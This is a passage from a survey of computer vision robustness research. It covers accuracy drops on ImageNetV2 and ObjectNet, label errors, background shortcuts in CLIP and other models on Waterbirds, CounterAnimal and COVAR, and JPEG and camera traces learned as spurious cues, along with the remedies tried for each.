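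The team collected 95,824 pictures and kept 50,000. The rejects included many photographs of screens, taken by people who didn't own the object, and models classify these very easily. The final set has 313 categories, and the comparison uses the 113 that are also in ImageNet.

Six networks from 2012 to 2018 performed 40 to 45% worse on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. The newer networks did better on both, but the gap stayed large. Because the researchers varied room, pose and angle together, the overall drop can't be attributed to any one of them. They also left some factors uncontrolled. ObjectNet contains only indoor objects that a person can move safely, some types of object still tend to be a particular colour, and people held some objects in their hands more often than others.

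Borji (2021) raised a different objection in *Contemplating real-world object classification*. ImageNet pictures usually show one object close up, whereas many ObjectNet pictures show several things in a cluttered room, so a network marked wrong may have named another object in the picture. He drew boxes around the labelled objects in all 18,574 pictures from the categories the two datasets share and gave networks only the contents of the boxes. Accuracy was 10 to 15% higher than Barbu and colleagues had reported for whole pictures. It was 20 to 30% higher than when he tested whole pictures with his own code, which gave lower scores than theirs. For bananas, accuracy rose from 26.9% to 70.3%.

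Even so, a large gap remained. Borji also noticed many pictures that people would find hard, though he calls that part of his analysis somewhat anecdotal.

Cropping ObjectNet pictures makes the task easier because someone has already found the object, so a fairer comparison would crop ImageNet pictures too. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabeled all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and drew boxes around the objects. Cropping to the largest object lowered accuracy by 5.6 to 11.0 points for the eight models they tested this way. These figures can't simply be combined with Borji's, because the models and labels differ, but they suggest that cropping both datasets would narrow the gap further. They also suggest that the surroundings in ImageNet pictures help models, while those in ObjectNet pictures hinder them.

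### Whether ImageNet progress helps with other tasks

ImageNet accuracy also matters to people who use ImageNet only for pre-training. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) tested whether models with higher ImageNet accuracy are better starting points for other tasks. They took 19 networks with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83% and fine-tuned each on six tasks. Specialists had collected the images for each task for a practical purpose, rather than taking them from the web.

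The table covers the networks that score above 70% on ImageNet. For each task, scored from 0 to 100, it shows how many points a fitted line rises for every ten points gained on ImageNet. The correlation measures how closely the networks follow that line.

| Task | Rise per 10 ImageNet points | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Locating proteins in microscope images | 2.9 | 0.26 |
| Animals in camera-trap photographs | 1.1 | 0.17 |
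| Skin cancer | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| Diseases of cassava leaves | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| Eye damage from diabetes | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Land use in satellite images | 0.0 | 0.05 |

Most networks already scored above 99% on the satellite images, so there was almost nothing left to gain. Scores on the eye images had levelled off even as networks improved on ImageNet, but there was still room for improvement. Varying the colours and geometry of the training pictures more strongly raised the score by about 3 points, and the winners of a public competition did even better.

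An earlier study led by Kornblith had found consistent gains on 12 other datasets, all gathered from the web. Fang and colleagues repeated its test on CIFAR-10 with their own method and again found a strong correlation, so the difference in results probably comes from the tasks. They suggest that ImageNet accuracy predicts success on other web pictures much better than on pictures from clinics or satellites. The trends in their results look strong across all 19 networks and fade only among the better ones.

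ImageNot, which Salaudeen and Hardt built as an alternative to ImageNet with a different distribution of images, points the other way. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, they trained six prominent learning algorithms on ImageNot, each of which had improved results on ImageNet, and found similar gains. Since the models learned from ImageNot's pictures, this is evidence that the algorithms are good in general, not that a model trained on ImageNet will recognise objects elsewhere.

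The two findings are compatible because six landmark algorithms probably differ more in quality than neighbours on a leaderboard do, and large improvements can carry over even if small ones don't.

### Newer models and corrected labels

The newest networks in the ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet results above date from 2018, so those results are now out of date. In the tests by Volkov and colleagues, a network called EVA-02 scores 91.3% on ImageNet's original labels, compared with 82.9% for the best model of 2018. At that level of accuracy, errors in the labels matter about as much as errors by the model. Seven trained annotators, helped by suggestions from models, found that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect. A third of the images show objects from more than one category, and 3.8% show no object from any category.

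With those last images left out, the new labels barely change EVA-02's score, which becomes 91.4%. The score of GPT-5.4, a general-purpose multimodal model, rises from 72.5% to 77.6%. Some rise is expected, because any of the marked objects now counts as a correct answer.

The ranking reverses on the 4,150 images whose original label was wrong but which do show an ImageNet object: GPT-5.4 is right on 44% of them and EVA-02 on only 34%. EVA-02's scores on the two sets of labels imply that it gave the wrong original label for at least another third of these images, which is unlikely to happen by chance with 1,000 categories. Some of the errors involve nearly identical species, which anyone might confuse, but EVA-02 was trained on ImageNet and has probably learned some of its labelling habits, so part of its score on the original labels reflects label bias rather than better recognition.

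ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet also contain labelling mistakes. Volkov and colleagues looked at pictures on which the models GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2 gave the same answer. In ImageNetV2, that answer contradicted the label for 11.2% of these pictures, compared with 4.7% in the relabelled ImageNet. From the difference, the researchers estimate that at least 436 pictures in ImageNetV2 are mislabelled. The same method happens to give 436 for ObjectNet too.

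They conclude that newer test sets amplify ImageNet's errors, but their comparison doesn't show that ImageNetV2 has more errors than the original ImageNet. Their baseline is a corrected ImageNet that allows several answers per picture, so the excess in ImageNetV2 includes pictures in which the models correctly named a second object.

### Lower scores, stable rankings and a shrinking gap

Models score lower on the new data in both ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, but the size of the drop depends as much on the pictures as on the models. Recht and colleagues could turn a drop of nearly 12 points into a gain of 2 by choosing different photographs from the same pool. A drop is therefore hard to interpret without an independent measure of how difficult the new pictures are.

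The evidence is stronger that models keep their ranking, at least when they differ clearly in accuracy and the pictures are similar to ImageNet's. The correction by Engstrom and colleagues does not change this finding. Rankings are less reliable for specialised images, as the eye and cassava results show, or when only some of the models learned from ImageNet's own labels.

The evidence that the gap shrinks as models improve is the weakest. It depends on the slope of 1.11, which falls to 1.01, with a margin of 0.09, after the correction for selection frequency. At that slope, a gain in accuracy on the old pictures comes with a roughly equal gain on the new ones. This is still evidence against serious overfitting, but it means the gap stays about the same size as models improve.

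Even the uncorrected figures are ambiguous. In percentage points, PNASNet's accuracy fell less on ImageNetV2 than AlexNet's did, by 10.7 points compared with 12.5. But AlexNet's error rate rose from 43.5% to 56.0%, a relative increase of 29%, while PNASNet's rose from 17.1% to 27.8%, a relative increase of 63%. Someone who cares about the relative increase in mistakes would conclude that the change of pictures hurt the better model more.

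## Animals on unusual backgrounds

Experiments with animals have isolated the effect of the background better than ObjectNet, which could not separate it from the effects of pose and camera angle. Each species tends to live in one kind of place, so photographs of it usually share a background, but the correct label stays the same when the background changes, as with a polar bear on grass.

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) tested models on pictures from camera traps, which stay in one place and photograph whatever walks past. All pictures from one camera have nearly the same background, and different animals visit different cameras, so a model could learn to associate a particular slope or bush with coyotes. The models did very well on new pictures from the cameras used in training and poorly on pictures from other cameras, especially when they had to classify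 the animal rather than just locate it. The paper also shows that a commercial recognition service found a cow on a pasture but missed cows on a beach.

A new location changes the background, but it may also change the light, the animals' distance from the camera, and how common each species is. To measure the effect of the background alone, researchers have to change it while keeping the animal the same.

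### Swapping the backgrounds of ImageNet pictures

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues did this in *Noise or Signal* (2020). They sorted ImageNet pictures into nine broad categories, such as dogs and birds, and cut the objects out of their backgrounds. They then made several versions of each picture, including these:

| Version | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Its own | Its own |
| Only-FG | Its own | Black |
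| Only-BG | Covered up | Its own |
| Mixed-Same | Its own | From another picture in the same category |
| Mixed-Rand | Its own | From a picture in a random category |

Models scored well above chance (11%) on backgrounds alone, so they can extract information about the category from a background, but they might ignore this information when the object is visible.

The drop in accuracy from Mixed-Same to Mixed-Rand, called the BG-gap, measures the effect of the wrong kind of background. Pictures in both sets contain a pasted object, whose unnatural edges could confuse a model on any background, but Mixed-Same pictures have a suitable background. Comparing Original with Mixed-Rand would combine the effects of pasting and background. If a model scored 95% on Original, 88% on Mixed-Same and 78% on Mixed-Rand (invented figures), pasting would account for 7 points of the 17-point drop and the wrong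 background for 10.

*Noise or Signal* also found that, for up to 87.5% of the objects a model classified correctly without a background, at least one background made the model fail. This is a worst case, since few photographs have a background chosen to mislead. More accurate models tended to depend less on the background.

Later models do fairly well on Mixed-Rand. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) report scores of 81.1% for a small version of OpenAI's CLIP and 91.9% for a larger one. When they cropped each picture to the object and made everything else grey, the scores rose to 85.6% and 95.2%. The wrong backgrounds therefore lowered the scores by roughly 3 to 5 points, although the crop also enlarged the object, which may explain some of the gain.

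Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, left the backgrounds in place and added random noise to parts of the picture. To find out which parts belonged to the object, they took the five features that a trained network relied on most for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and asked paid workers whether each feature responded to the object or to something else. The workers judged 630 of the 5,000 features to be spurious, including all five in 15 categories. A feature that seemed to detect mountains was spurious for the ibex and the marmot but a proper feature for "volcano".

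The researchers then tested 42 models, once with noise outside the object (core accuracy) and once with noise on the object (spurious accuracy). Some models tolerate noise better than others wherever it is, so they divided the difference by the largest one possible for a model with the same mean, m:

relative core sensitivity = (core − spurious) / (2 × min(m, 1 − m))

For example, a network with a core accuracy of 52.0% and a spurious accuracy of 12.1% has a mean of about 32%, so its sensitivity is 39.9 / 64.1, or 0.62. Convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, averaged 0.41. Vision transformers, which cut the image into square patches and compare them, averaged 0.23. CLIP models with vision transformers had the lowest values. Their low values suggest that they rely heavily on the surroundings, but a picture that is mostly noise is unlike anything in CLIP's training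 data, so the noise itself might have disrupted the models.

Singla and colleagues also tried to train a network to rely on the object. They added noise to the surroundings in some of the training pictures and penalised the network for being sensitive to pixels outside the object. Core accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.9%, and accuracy on clean pictures did not fall. Part of the gain is unsurprising, since the training pictures contained the same kind of noise as the test pictures.

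### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks* (2020). They cut birds out of CUB, a dataset of photos of 200 bird species, and pasted them onto scene photos from the Places dataset. The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. In the test set, half of each kind are on water and half on land, so the background does not predict the type of bird.

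Ranasinghe, McKinzie and colleagues (2022), in *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, tested OpenAI's CLIP zero-shot on this dataset. They gave it phrases to match but did not train it on any of the dataset's pictures.

| Group | Training pictures | Test pictures | CLIP's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 2,255 | 99.1 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 2,255 | 90.5 |
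| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 642 | 70.1 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 642 | 88.3 |

CLIP's accuracy on waterbirds falls from 88.3% on water to 70.1% on land. Landbirds show the opposite pattern, so poor visibility against trees and undergrowth is unlikely to explain the drop. Both results are consistent with a model that treats water as evidence for a waterbird. CLIP was not trained on the Waterbirds dataset, so it must have learned the association from its own training data.

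The table also shows why researchers report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group has the lowest score. CLIP's average over the test pictures is about 91%. It would be about 96% if the test set had the same mix as the training set, where only 56 of the 4,795 pictures show waterbirds on land. CLIP would still be wrong on three in ten pictures of waterbirds on land, but there would be too few of them to lower the average much.

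Sagawa and colleagues used the groups in training as well. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all pictures, so 56 pictures barely affect it. Their method, group DRO, minimises the loss of the worst group:

minimise over θ: max(L₁, L₂, L₃, L₄)

Here θ is the network's weights and each L is the average loss in one group. A large network can memorise the 56 pictures, which brings their loss close to zero without the network learning anything useful. The method therefore also needs strong regularisation, which limits how closely the network can fit its training data. Rubinstein and colleagues list a worst-group accuracy of 89.9% for group DRO and 91.8% for DFR, a simpler method that retrains only the network's last layer on data with equal numbers from each group. Both methods need background labels for at least some pictures, and neither can balance groups if one is empty.

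Ranasinghe and colleagues changed the network instead. CLIP summarises a whole image in a single list of features. CLIPpy, their modified version, takes the strongest response to each feature anywhere in the image, and it starts from an image network that has already learned to separate objects without labels. CLIPpy scored 76.9% for waterbirds on water and 74.9% on land, while an ordinary CLIP that the team trained for comparison fell from 80.2% to 48.1%. Despite CLIPpy's small gap, OpenAI's CLIP is more accurate than CLIPpy in every group except waterbirds on land.

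A third approach is to remove the background at test time. Rubinstein and colleagues used a segmentation model to divide each picture into pieces, then gave CLIP only the piece that showed the bird. Worst-group accuracy rose from 83.6% to 96.0%. However, their program found that piece by using the true label, picking whichever piece made the right answer most probable. Without the label, a rule based on the uncertainty of five CLIP models reached only 86.8%. Choosing the piece on which CLIP was most confident gave 78.6%, which was worse than leaving the background in. Separating the bird from its surroundings seems to be easier than identifying which piece is the bird.

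Before any remedy, CLIP's zero-shot worst-group accuracy is 70.1% in one of these studies, 83.6% in another, and 51.3% in a third, described below. The studies use different versions of CLIP and may also use different phrases to describe the classes. Rubinstein and colleagues, for example, compared each picture with the names of all the species, then sorted the answers into land and water species. A worst-group score therefore depends on the phrases as well as on the image network.

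### CounterAnimal

Waterbirds consists of artificial pictures, and most other tests of this kind target cues that ImageNet models tend to learn. Qizhou Wang, Yong Lin and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* that such tests may make CLIP look more robust than it is, because it was trained on different data. Their dataset, CounterAnimal, has real photographs of 45 kinds of animal from iNaturalist, a nature website. They grouped each animal's photographs by background and chose two groups, one of which a CLIP model classified much less accurately than the other. Polar bears on snow, for instance, are in the "common" set, and polar bears on bare ground are in the harder "counter" set.

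Rubinstein and colleagues report that OpenAI's larger CLIP scores 15.0 points lower on the counter set than on the common set. Wang and colleagues found that CLIP models of many designs, trained on various datasets, also score lower on the counter set, but that the effect is much smaller for models trained on ImageNet.

The researchers picked the pairs because a CLIP model did badly on them, so CLIP models were bound to look worse than models with different weaknesses. The result therefore doesn't show that ImageNet models rely less on backgrounds in general, and a dataset built around the failures of an ImageNet model might well favour CLIP. But it does undermine the idea that training on captions protects a model from spurious cues. Wang and colleagues support this with a theoretical argument that CLIP's training objective provides no extra robustness. Training rewards any feature that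 helps to match a picture with its caption, including snow if captions about polar bears usually accompany snowy pictures.

They also found that larger models and better-filtered training data reduce the drop. The figures from Rubinstein and colleagues fit this. A CLIP model the same size as OpenAI's but trained on DataComp has a gap of about 10 points. A larger model trained on DFN-5B, a filtered collection of 5 billion image-text pairs, has a gap of about 6 points.

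### Whether the uncommon photographs are harder

The two sets in CounterAnimal contain different photographs, so the animals in the counter set might be smaller, partly hidden or in odd poses. Rubinstein and colleagues tested this by removing the backgrounds from both sets. If the backgrounds caused the whole accuracy gap between the sets, the gap should disappear.

For OpenAI's CLIP, the gap fell from 15.0 to 8.5 points. It hardly changed for the DataComp and DFN-5B models, staying at about 10 and 6 points, and it was above 5 points for every CLIP model tested. Using the true label to choose the animal made little difference here, since the gap was 8.8 points without it.

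More than half of the gap for OpenAI's CLIP, and almost all of it for the two stronger models, seems to come from harder photographs. Even the 6.5 points that disappeared when the backgrounds were removed may not all be due to the background. Each picture was also cropped to the animal and enlarged, which would narrow the gap if animals in the counter set tend to be smaller. The results still support the claim that better data helps. Without backgrounds, OpenAI's CLIP has a gap similar to the one the DataComp model had with them, which suggests that the DataComp model never relied much on the background.

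*Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) examines which part of a photograph led CLIP to a wrong answer. The method groups the patches of an image into clusters with similar features, such as fur or grass, and hides one cluster at a time from the network. The more this weakens the match between the image and the chosen label, the more that cluster mattered. If the important clusters lie mostly outside the animal, the paper counts the error as background-driven.

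A medium-sized CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the common set and 46.6% of the counter set, a gap of 14.5 points. Only 6.23% of the errors in the common set and 7.26% in the counter set were background-driven, or about 2.0% and 3.4% of the photographs in each set. These errors would explain only 1.4 points of the gap. In most errors, the model confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

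This method probably underestimates the role of the background. Suppose a model can't reliably tell two similar birds apart and uses water in the picture to choose the right one. On a photograph without water, it picks the wrong species. The important clusters are then on the bird, so the method records a confusion between similar animals, even though the missing water caused the error. Counting errors also leaves out correct answers that depend on the background. In an example from Agarwal and colleagues, CLIP correctly identified a water ouzel, a bird that lives by streams, from the surrounding water. Removing the background is the more direct test, and it suggests a larger effect, at least for OpenAI's CLIP.

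### COVAR

Agarwal and colleagues then built COVAR, a dataset that keeps the object the same while changing one thing at a time. They took 50 ImageNet pictures from each of 33 categories, including zebras, slugs and submarines. They used an image-editing model to place every object in the same 20 settings, such as a beach, a living room and a railway track, which gave 33,000 pictures. They made 11 more versions of each, for example by shrinking the object, turning it or showing it from another angle, for a total of 396,000.

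A medium-sized CLIP model was on average 23.8 points less accurate on the new backgrounds than on the original photographs. The drop varied widely, from little or none for chimpanzees and warplanes to more than 50 points for slugs and water ouzels. The background clearly influenced some of the errors. CLIP labelled a spider on a beach as a crab, and it often answered "locomotive" or "bullet train" for pictures with railway tracks, whatever the object was.

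COVAR avoids the main weakness of CounterAnimal by showing the same animal on every background. But it compares edited pictures with untouched photographs, so the 23.8 points include any damage done by the editing. Xiao and colleagues controlled for this with Mixed-Same, and a similar control, with each object edited into a typical setting, would help here.

The researchers tested 18 CLIP-type models, eight of which are shown in the table. The letter in a model's name gives the size of its network (B for base, L for large, H for huge), and the number gives the width of its image patches in pixels.

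| Model | Training data | Accuracy, new backgrounds (%) | Errors driven by background (%) | Accuracy, shrunken objects (%) | Errors driven by background (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B/32 | OpenAI | 47.9 | 14.0 | 22.1 | 38.2 |
| B/32 | DataComp | 55.8 | 23.6 | 24.2 | 50.7 |
| B/16 | OpenAI | 52.2 | 15.6 | 25.0 | 33.9 |
| B/16 | DataComp | 55.7 | 14.2 | 27.2 | 30.5 |
| L/14 | OpenAI | 56.5 | 17.1 | 28.3 | 30.1 |
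| L/14 | DataComp | 62.2 | 15.7 | 32.6 | 30.2 |
| L/14 | LAION | 59.7 | 16.9 | 30.1 | 35.5 |
| H/14 | DFN-5B | 65.2 | 15.9 | 39.3 | 30.4 |

Larger models make fewer errors, including somewhat fewer caused by the background, but the share caused by the background is similar. Among the LAION models, that share was 16.9% for L/14 and 17.8% for the even larger bigG.

Agarwal and colleagues write that models trained on curated data such as DataComp rely less on the background. Their figures support this for the two networks with smaller patches, though the differences are small. For B/32, the DataComp model is clearly worse. About 10% of its answers on new backgrounds are errors caused by the background, compared with 7% for OpenAI's model. The claim that small patches reduce reliance on the background holds for the DataComp models, but for OpenAI's it holds only when the objects are small.

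Shrinking the object had the strongest effect. Accuracy roughly halved, and the share of background-driven errors about doubled for most models. In one example, CLIP recognised an elephant on a railway track but called it a freight car when the elephant was made smaller. Relying more on the background can be reasonable when the object is hard to see, and people do it too. Showing the object from a new angle lowered accuracy almost as much as shrinking it, but without a comparable increase in background-driven errors.

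### Training an encoder to ignore the background

Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, tried to remove the background from CLIP's features before they are used for any particular task. Their method assumes that the features of a scene are roughly the features of the object plus those of the background. To check this, they pasted objects onto backgrounds 300,000 times and compared the features of each combined picture with the sum of the features of its object and background. The average cosine similarity, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.82 for the medium-sized CLIP, 0.91 for SigLIP 2 (a newer encoder of the same type), and between 0.66 and 0.75 for networks trained without captions.

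These scores are less impressive than they look because encoders of this type give all photographs fairly similar features, as Zaazou and Thomas mention. If every pair of pictures, related or not, had a similarity of 0.8, the score would automatically be 0.84. But their method needs only a rough version of the idea.

The method, called BAP, has two steps. First, they paste an object onto many random backgrounds, compute CLIP's features for each picture and take the average. The object's contribution is the same each time, while the backgrounds blur into a general average that is the same for every object and so can't help to tell objects apart. They call the result an anchor. Second, they paste the object onto new backgrounds and train the encoder to produce the anchor every time, with the loss

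loss = 1 − cos(features of the picture, anchor)

They then froze the encoder and trained a linear probe on Waterbirds, once with the usual 95% correlation between bird and background and once with a perfect correlation. In the perfect case, every training picture shows a waterbird on water or a landbird on land. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Encoder or method | 95% correlation | 100% correlation |
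|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 61.6 | 24.5 |
| CLIP trained to classify the same pasted pictures | 82.7 | 71.4 |
| CLIP with the last layer retrained (DFR) | 91.3 | Not applicable |
| CLIP with BAP | 92.1 | 91.8 |

The model in the second row is a control, trained on the same pasted pictures as BAP but with ordinary labels. It achieved about 70% of BAP's improvement in both columns, so most of the benefit came from training on birds against random backgrounds, and the rest came from the anchors. The anchors matter more on unfamiliar pictures. With two arbitrary targets in their place, one for each class, worst-group accuracy was still 90.2% on artificial pictures like those in training but fell as low as 11.7% on real ones.

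In the first row, a linear probe trained on CLIP's features with perfectly correlated data had much lower worst-group accuracy than zero-shot classification, which uses no training pictures and scored 51.3%. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, likewise found that comparing images with text was more robust to spurious correlations than training linear classifiers on the image features. The Waterbirds figures suggest that this advantage depends on the data, since the probe overtook zero-shot classification when 5% of the training pictures broke the pattern. BAP raised the zero-shot score as well, to 72.1%.

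Waterbirds is a favourable test for BAP, because Zaazou and Thomas took their birds and backgrounds from CUB and Places, the same two collections that Sagawa and colleagues used to build Waterbirds. Tests on real photographs are more informative. On two pairs of similar birds from CounterAnimal, with species and background perfectly correlated in the training data, BAP's worst-group accuracy was more than 10 points higher than ordinary CLIP's. In another test, every car in the training data was on grass and every truck was on water. BAP's lead there was 30 points, even though the pasted pictures had included no trucks, so the encoder had learned something about vehicles in general.

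BAP needs only a small number of cut-out objects. With 50 cut-outs pasted onto enough backgrounds, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was within 3 points of the result with about 5,000. Rough outlines also worked, but plain boxes around the birds lowered worst-group accuracy from 91.6% to 82.5%. The method can't help when the misleading cue is part of the object. It is also designed to make the encoder worse at recognising backgrounds, so it would be a poor choice for a program that has to describe the whole scene.

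## Compression and camera traces as learned cues

Few people notice how strongly a photograph was compressed or what kind of camera took it, but both leave marks in the pixels. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested 47 image encoders and found that many retain these marks in their features, where they can change which object the encoder recognises.

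That study could not establish why. A year later, largely the same team returned to the question in *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026), training networks on data in which they had set how strongly compression correlated with the label. This tests inheritance from training data more directly than examining finished models, whose training data nobody controlled.

### What the encoders retain

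Ramos and colleagues saved each ImageNet picture with one of six JPEG settings, chosen at random, and trained a linear probe to recover the setting from an encoder's frozen features. Each setting combined a quality level with a choice of whether to store colour at a lower resolution than brightness. Guessing gives 16.7% accuracy. The best CLIP-type encoders exceeded 80%, although people often cannot see the differences between settings. ConvNeXt networks trained only on object labels also did well. Encoders trained without labels or captions, such as DINOv2, generally did worst.

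Camera traces are harder to isolate because people use different cameras for different subjects. If bird photographers favour long lenses, a probe could guess the lens from the bird. The team therefore collected 356,459 Flickr photographs with camera records, made sure no photographer's pictures appeared in both the training and test sets, and masked the central 95% of every picture. All the CLIP-type encoders still identified the manufacturer more than 20% of the time, and some more than 30%. Guessing at random among the nine manufacturers would be right 11.1% of the time.

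In the conference version of their paper, Ramos and colleagues masked only 90% of each image and did not give every encoder the same crop. They found camera traces mainly in CLIP models and ConvNeXts. In the revised version, all types of encoder retain these traces, and the label-free encoders score highest for some camera settings. The contrast between encoder types is therefore less clear for cameras than for compression.

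### When the wrong examples share the processing

The researchers also measured how the traces affect recognition. They used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which finds the training pictures whose features are most similar to the test picture's and gives it their most common label.

The experiment used two versions of the training pictures for each test picture. In the first, pictures of the correct class had the test picture's JPEG setting and all the others had a different one. In the second, the settings were swapped. An encoder that ignored compression would be equally accurate with both versions. Compression's distraction score is the drop in accuracy from the first version to the second. For example, a drop from 80% to 70% (invented figures) would give a score of 10 points.

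JPEG settings had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing, and CLIP-type encoders were the most sensitive. These results are a worst case, because the researchers used the true label to decide how to process each training picture. When they assigned settings at random instead, accuracy was typically only slightly lower than when all pictures had the same settings.

The camera test used 730 pairs of real photographs. Each pair showed the same thing from the same angle, with one picture taken on a recent smartphone and the other on an older digital camera. Given one picture, an encoder had to find its partner in a collection. One encoder almost always found the partner when the other pictures in the collection came from the partner's type of camera, but its success rate fell below 85% when they came from the same type of camera as the given picture.

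### Assigning compression to ImageNet classes

Ramos and colleagues suspected that CLIP retains traces because its training, unlike DINOv2's, lacks strong augmentation such as blur and colour changes. When they added such augmentation to CLIP's training, compression became much harder to recover. But SigLIP, which also trains without heavy augmentation, retains less information about JPEG settings than other CLIP-type models, so the lack of augmentation can't be the whole explanation.

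Stojnić and colleagues proposed that the training data reward a network for using the traces. They defined 22 JPEG settings, from 11 quality levels and two ways of storing colour, and randomly assigned one to each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Then they saved every training picture again. With probability p, a picture got its class's setting, and otherwise it got a random one of the 22. The probability that a picture has its class's setting is therefore

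p + (1 − p)/22

which is 4.5% when p is zero, 52% when p is 50%, and 100% when p is 100%. The photographs and labels are the same in every version.

Even at p = 100%, compression alone can't identify an object, because about 45 classes share each setting. A network that detected the setting perfectly and used no other information would be right about 2% of the time. But it could rule out the other 955 classes, and would need the image's content only to choose among the remaining 45.

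The researchers trained ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on each version. At p = 0, a probe recovered JPEG settings with close to chance accuracy. As p rose, the probe became more accurate and the distraction score increased.

On ordinary ImageNet test images, accuracy hardly changed while p was low, then fell increasingly as p rose. On test images compressed by the same scheme as the training set, accuracy rose with p because the compression setting still narrows down the class. On ordinary images, the setting has no such connection to the class and may even suggest a wrong one. The network has also learned less about image content because training required less of it. Testing only on a random split of the p = 100% data would have made the worst object recogniser look like the best.

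The researchers saw the same pattern with two vision transformers, and when they gave each class a typical amount of resizing instead of a JPEG setting. When they tied only the JPEG setting to the labels, resizing, camera maker and aperture also became easier to recover from the features. The network seems to have become more sensitive to fine pixel detail in general.

Probes at different depths help to show that the network uses the traces rather than merely failing to discard them. In every version, compression was easy to detect after the second of ResNet-50's five blocks of layers. In the deepest blocks, it became harder to detect in the network trained on ordinary ImageNet but kept getting easier in the one trained with a strong correlation.

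JPEG settings were easier to recover from a network trained on untouched ImageNet than from the p = 0 network, which Stojnić and colleagues take as a sign that ImageNet already contains some correlation between JPEG settings and class. This comparison is less convincing because saving the p = 0 network's training pictures with random settings is also a form of augmentation. It shows the network every setting in every class and so may teach it to ignore compression.

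Another of their experiments makes this alternative more plausible. They trained a network on images generated by Stable Diffusion, all saved with the same high-quality JPEG parameters. A probe still recovered JPEG settings with 29.9% accuracy, and the distraction score was 2.0 points, similar to the results for ordinary ImageNet. The researchers suggest that the generator had reproduced traces from its own training data. A network may also retain some sensitivity to compression simply because nothing in training taught it to ignore compression. The rise in sensitivity with p is good evidence that correlation increases the effect, but correlation need not be the only cause.

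### Camera settings and captions in LAION

The team measured such correlations with Cramér's V, which runs from 0, when two sets of categories are unrelated, to 1, when one completely determines the other. In the ImageNet experiment, V is roughly equal to p.

Stojnić and colleagues studied camera settings in the roughly 40 million pictures from a cleaned version of LAION that still had camera records. They sorted the captions into 6,238 topics and found that camera settings varied with the topic. Football pictures, for instance, tended to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. The researchers then drew three subsets of 6.4 million images each and treated each combination of manufacturer, aperture, exposure and light sensitivity as one category.

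| Subset | Selection | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger | For each camera combination, only its 40 most common topics | 0.396 |
| Baseline | Random sample | 0.255 |
| Weaker | For each camera combination, equal numbers from its topics | 0.166 |

Stojnić and colleagues trained networks on each subset with CLIP's method. The stronger subset consistently produced the highest distraction scores, and the weaker one usually produced the lowest. Object recognition was best after training on the weaker subset and worst after training on the stronger one. The probes gave no clear result. The researchers give more weight to distraction, which is reasonable because it measures an effect on recognition, but only one of their two measures of sensitivity supports the conclusion.

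These results are weaker evidence than the ImageNet experiment because the three networks saw different photographs. Restricting each camera combination to 40 topics may also have reduced the variety of pictures within each topic, which alone could harm recognition. The researchers found that common topics stayed common in all three subsets, so the mix of topics probably explains only part of the difference.

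### Removing the traces, and what it costs

Removing colour to block a camera cue is older than CLIP. In *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015) trained a network to predict the relative position of two patches of a photograph, hoping that it would have to recognise objects. For some pictures, the network instead used colour fringes from the lens, which reveal where in the image a patch came from. The fringes appear because some cameras shrink one colour channel slightly towards the centre of the image.

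To confirm this, they trained a network to predict where a single patch came from in an image. On the tenth of images where it did best, its average error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre. Removing the difference between green and magenta raised the error to 0.321, erasing more than half of the network's advantage over guessing the centre. The network was trained without labels or captions, so leaving them out doesn't guarantee that a model will avoid learning camera cues.

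Stojnić and colleagues tested two remedies on networks trained with ordinary ImageNet pictures. The first adds blur, random colour changes (colour jitter) and conversion to greyscale during training. Blur alone made the networks less sensitive to processing but had little effect on their sensitivity to camera traces. Using all three reduced both sensitivities.

The second method, adversarial removal, works on an encoder that has already been trained. The researchers add one linear layer after it and train a classifier to identify JPEG settings from that layer's output. Then they hold the classifier fixed and adjust the layer to make the classifier's predictions as uninformative as possible. Other terms in the loss keep the new features close to the old ones and push apart the features of images that share a setting. The researchers repeat the classifier training and layer adjustment ten times.

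The table shows the results for ResNet-50. The recovery and accuracy columns are percentages, and the distraction columns are in points.

| Remedy | JPEG setting recovered | Camera maker recovered | Distraction, JPEG | Distraction, resizing | Distraction, camera type | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3 | 23.8 | 2.7 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 78.2 |
| Augmentation in training | 30.7 | 21.4 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 77.3 |
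| Adversarial removal | 31.2 | 19.4 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 77.2 |
| Both | 24.7 | 18.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 76.5 |

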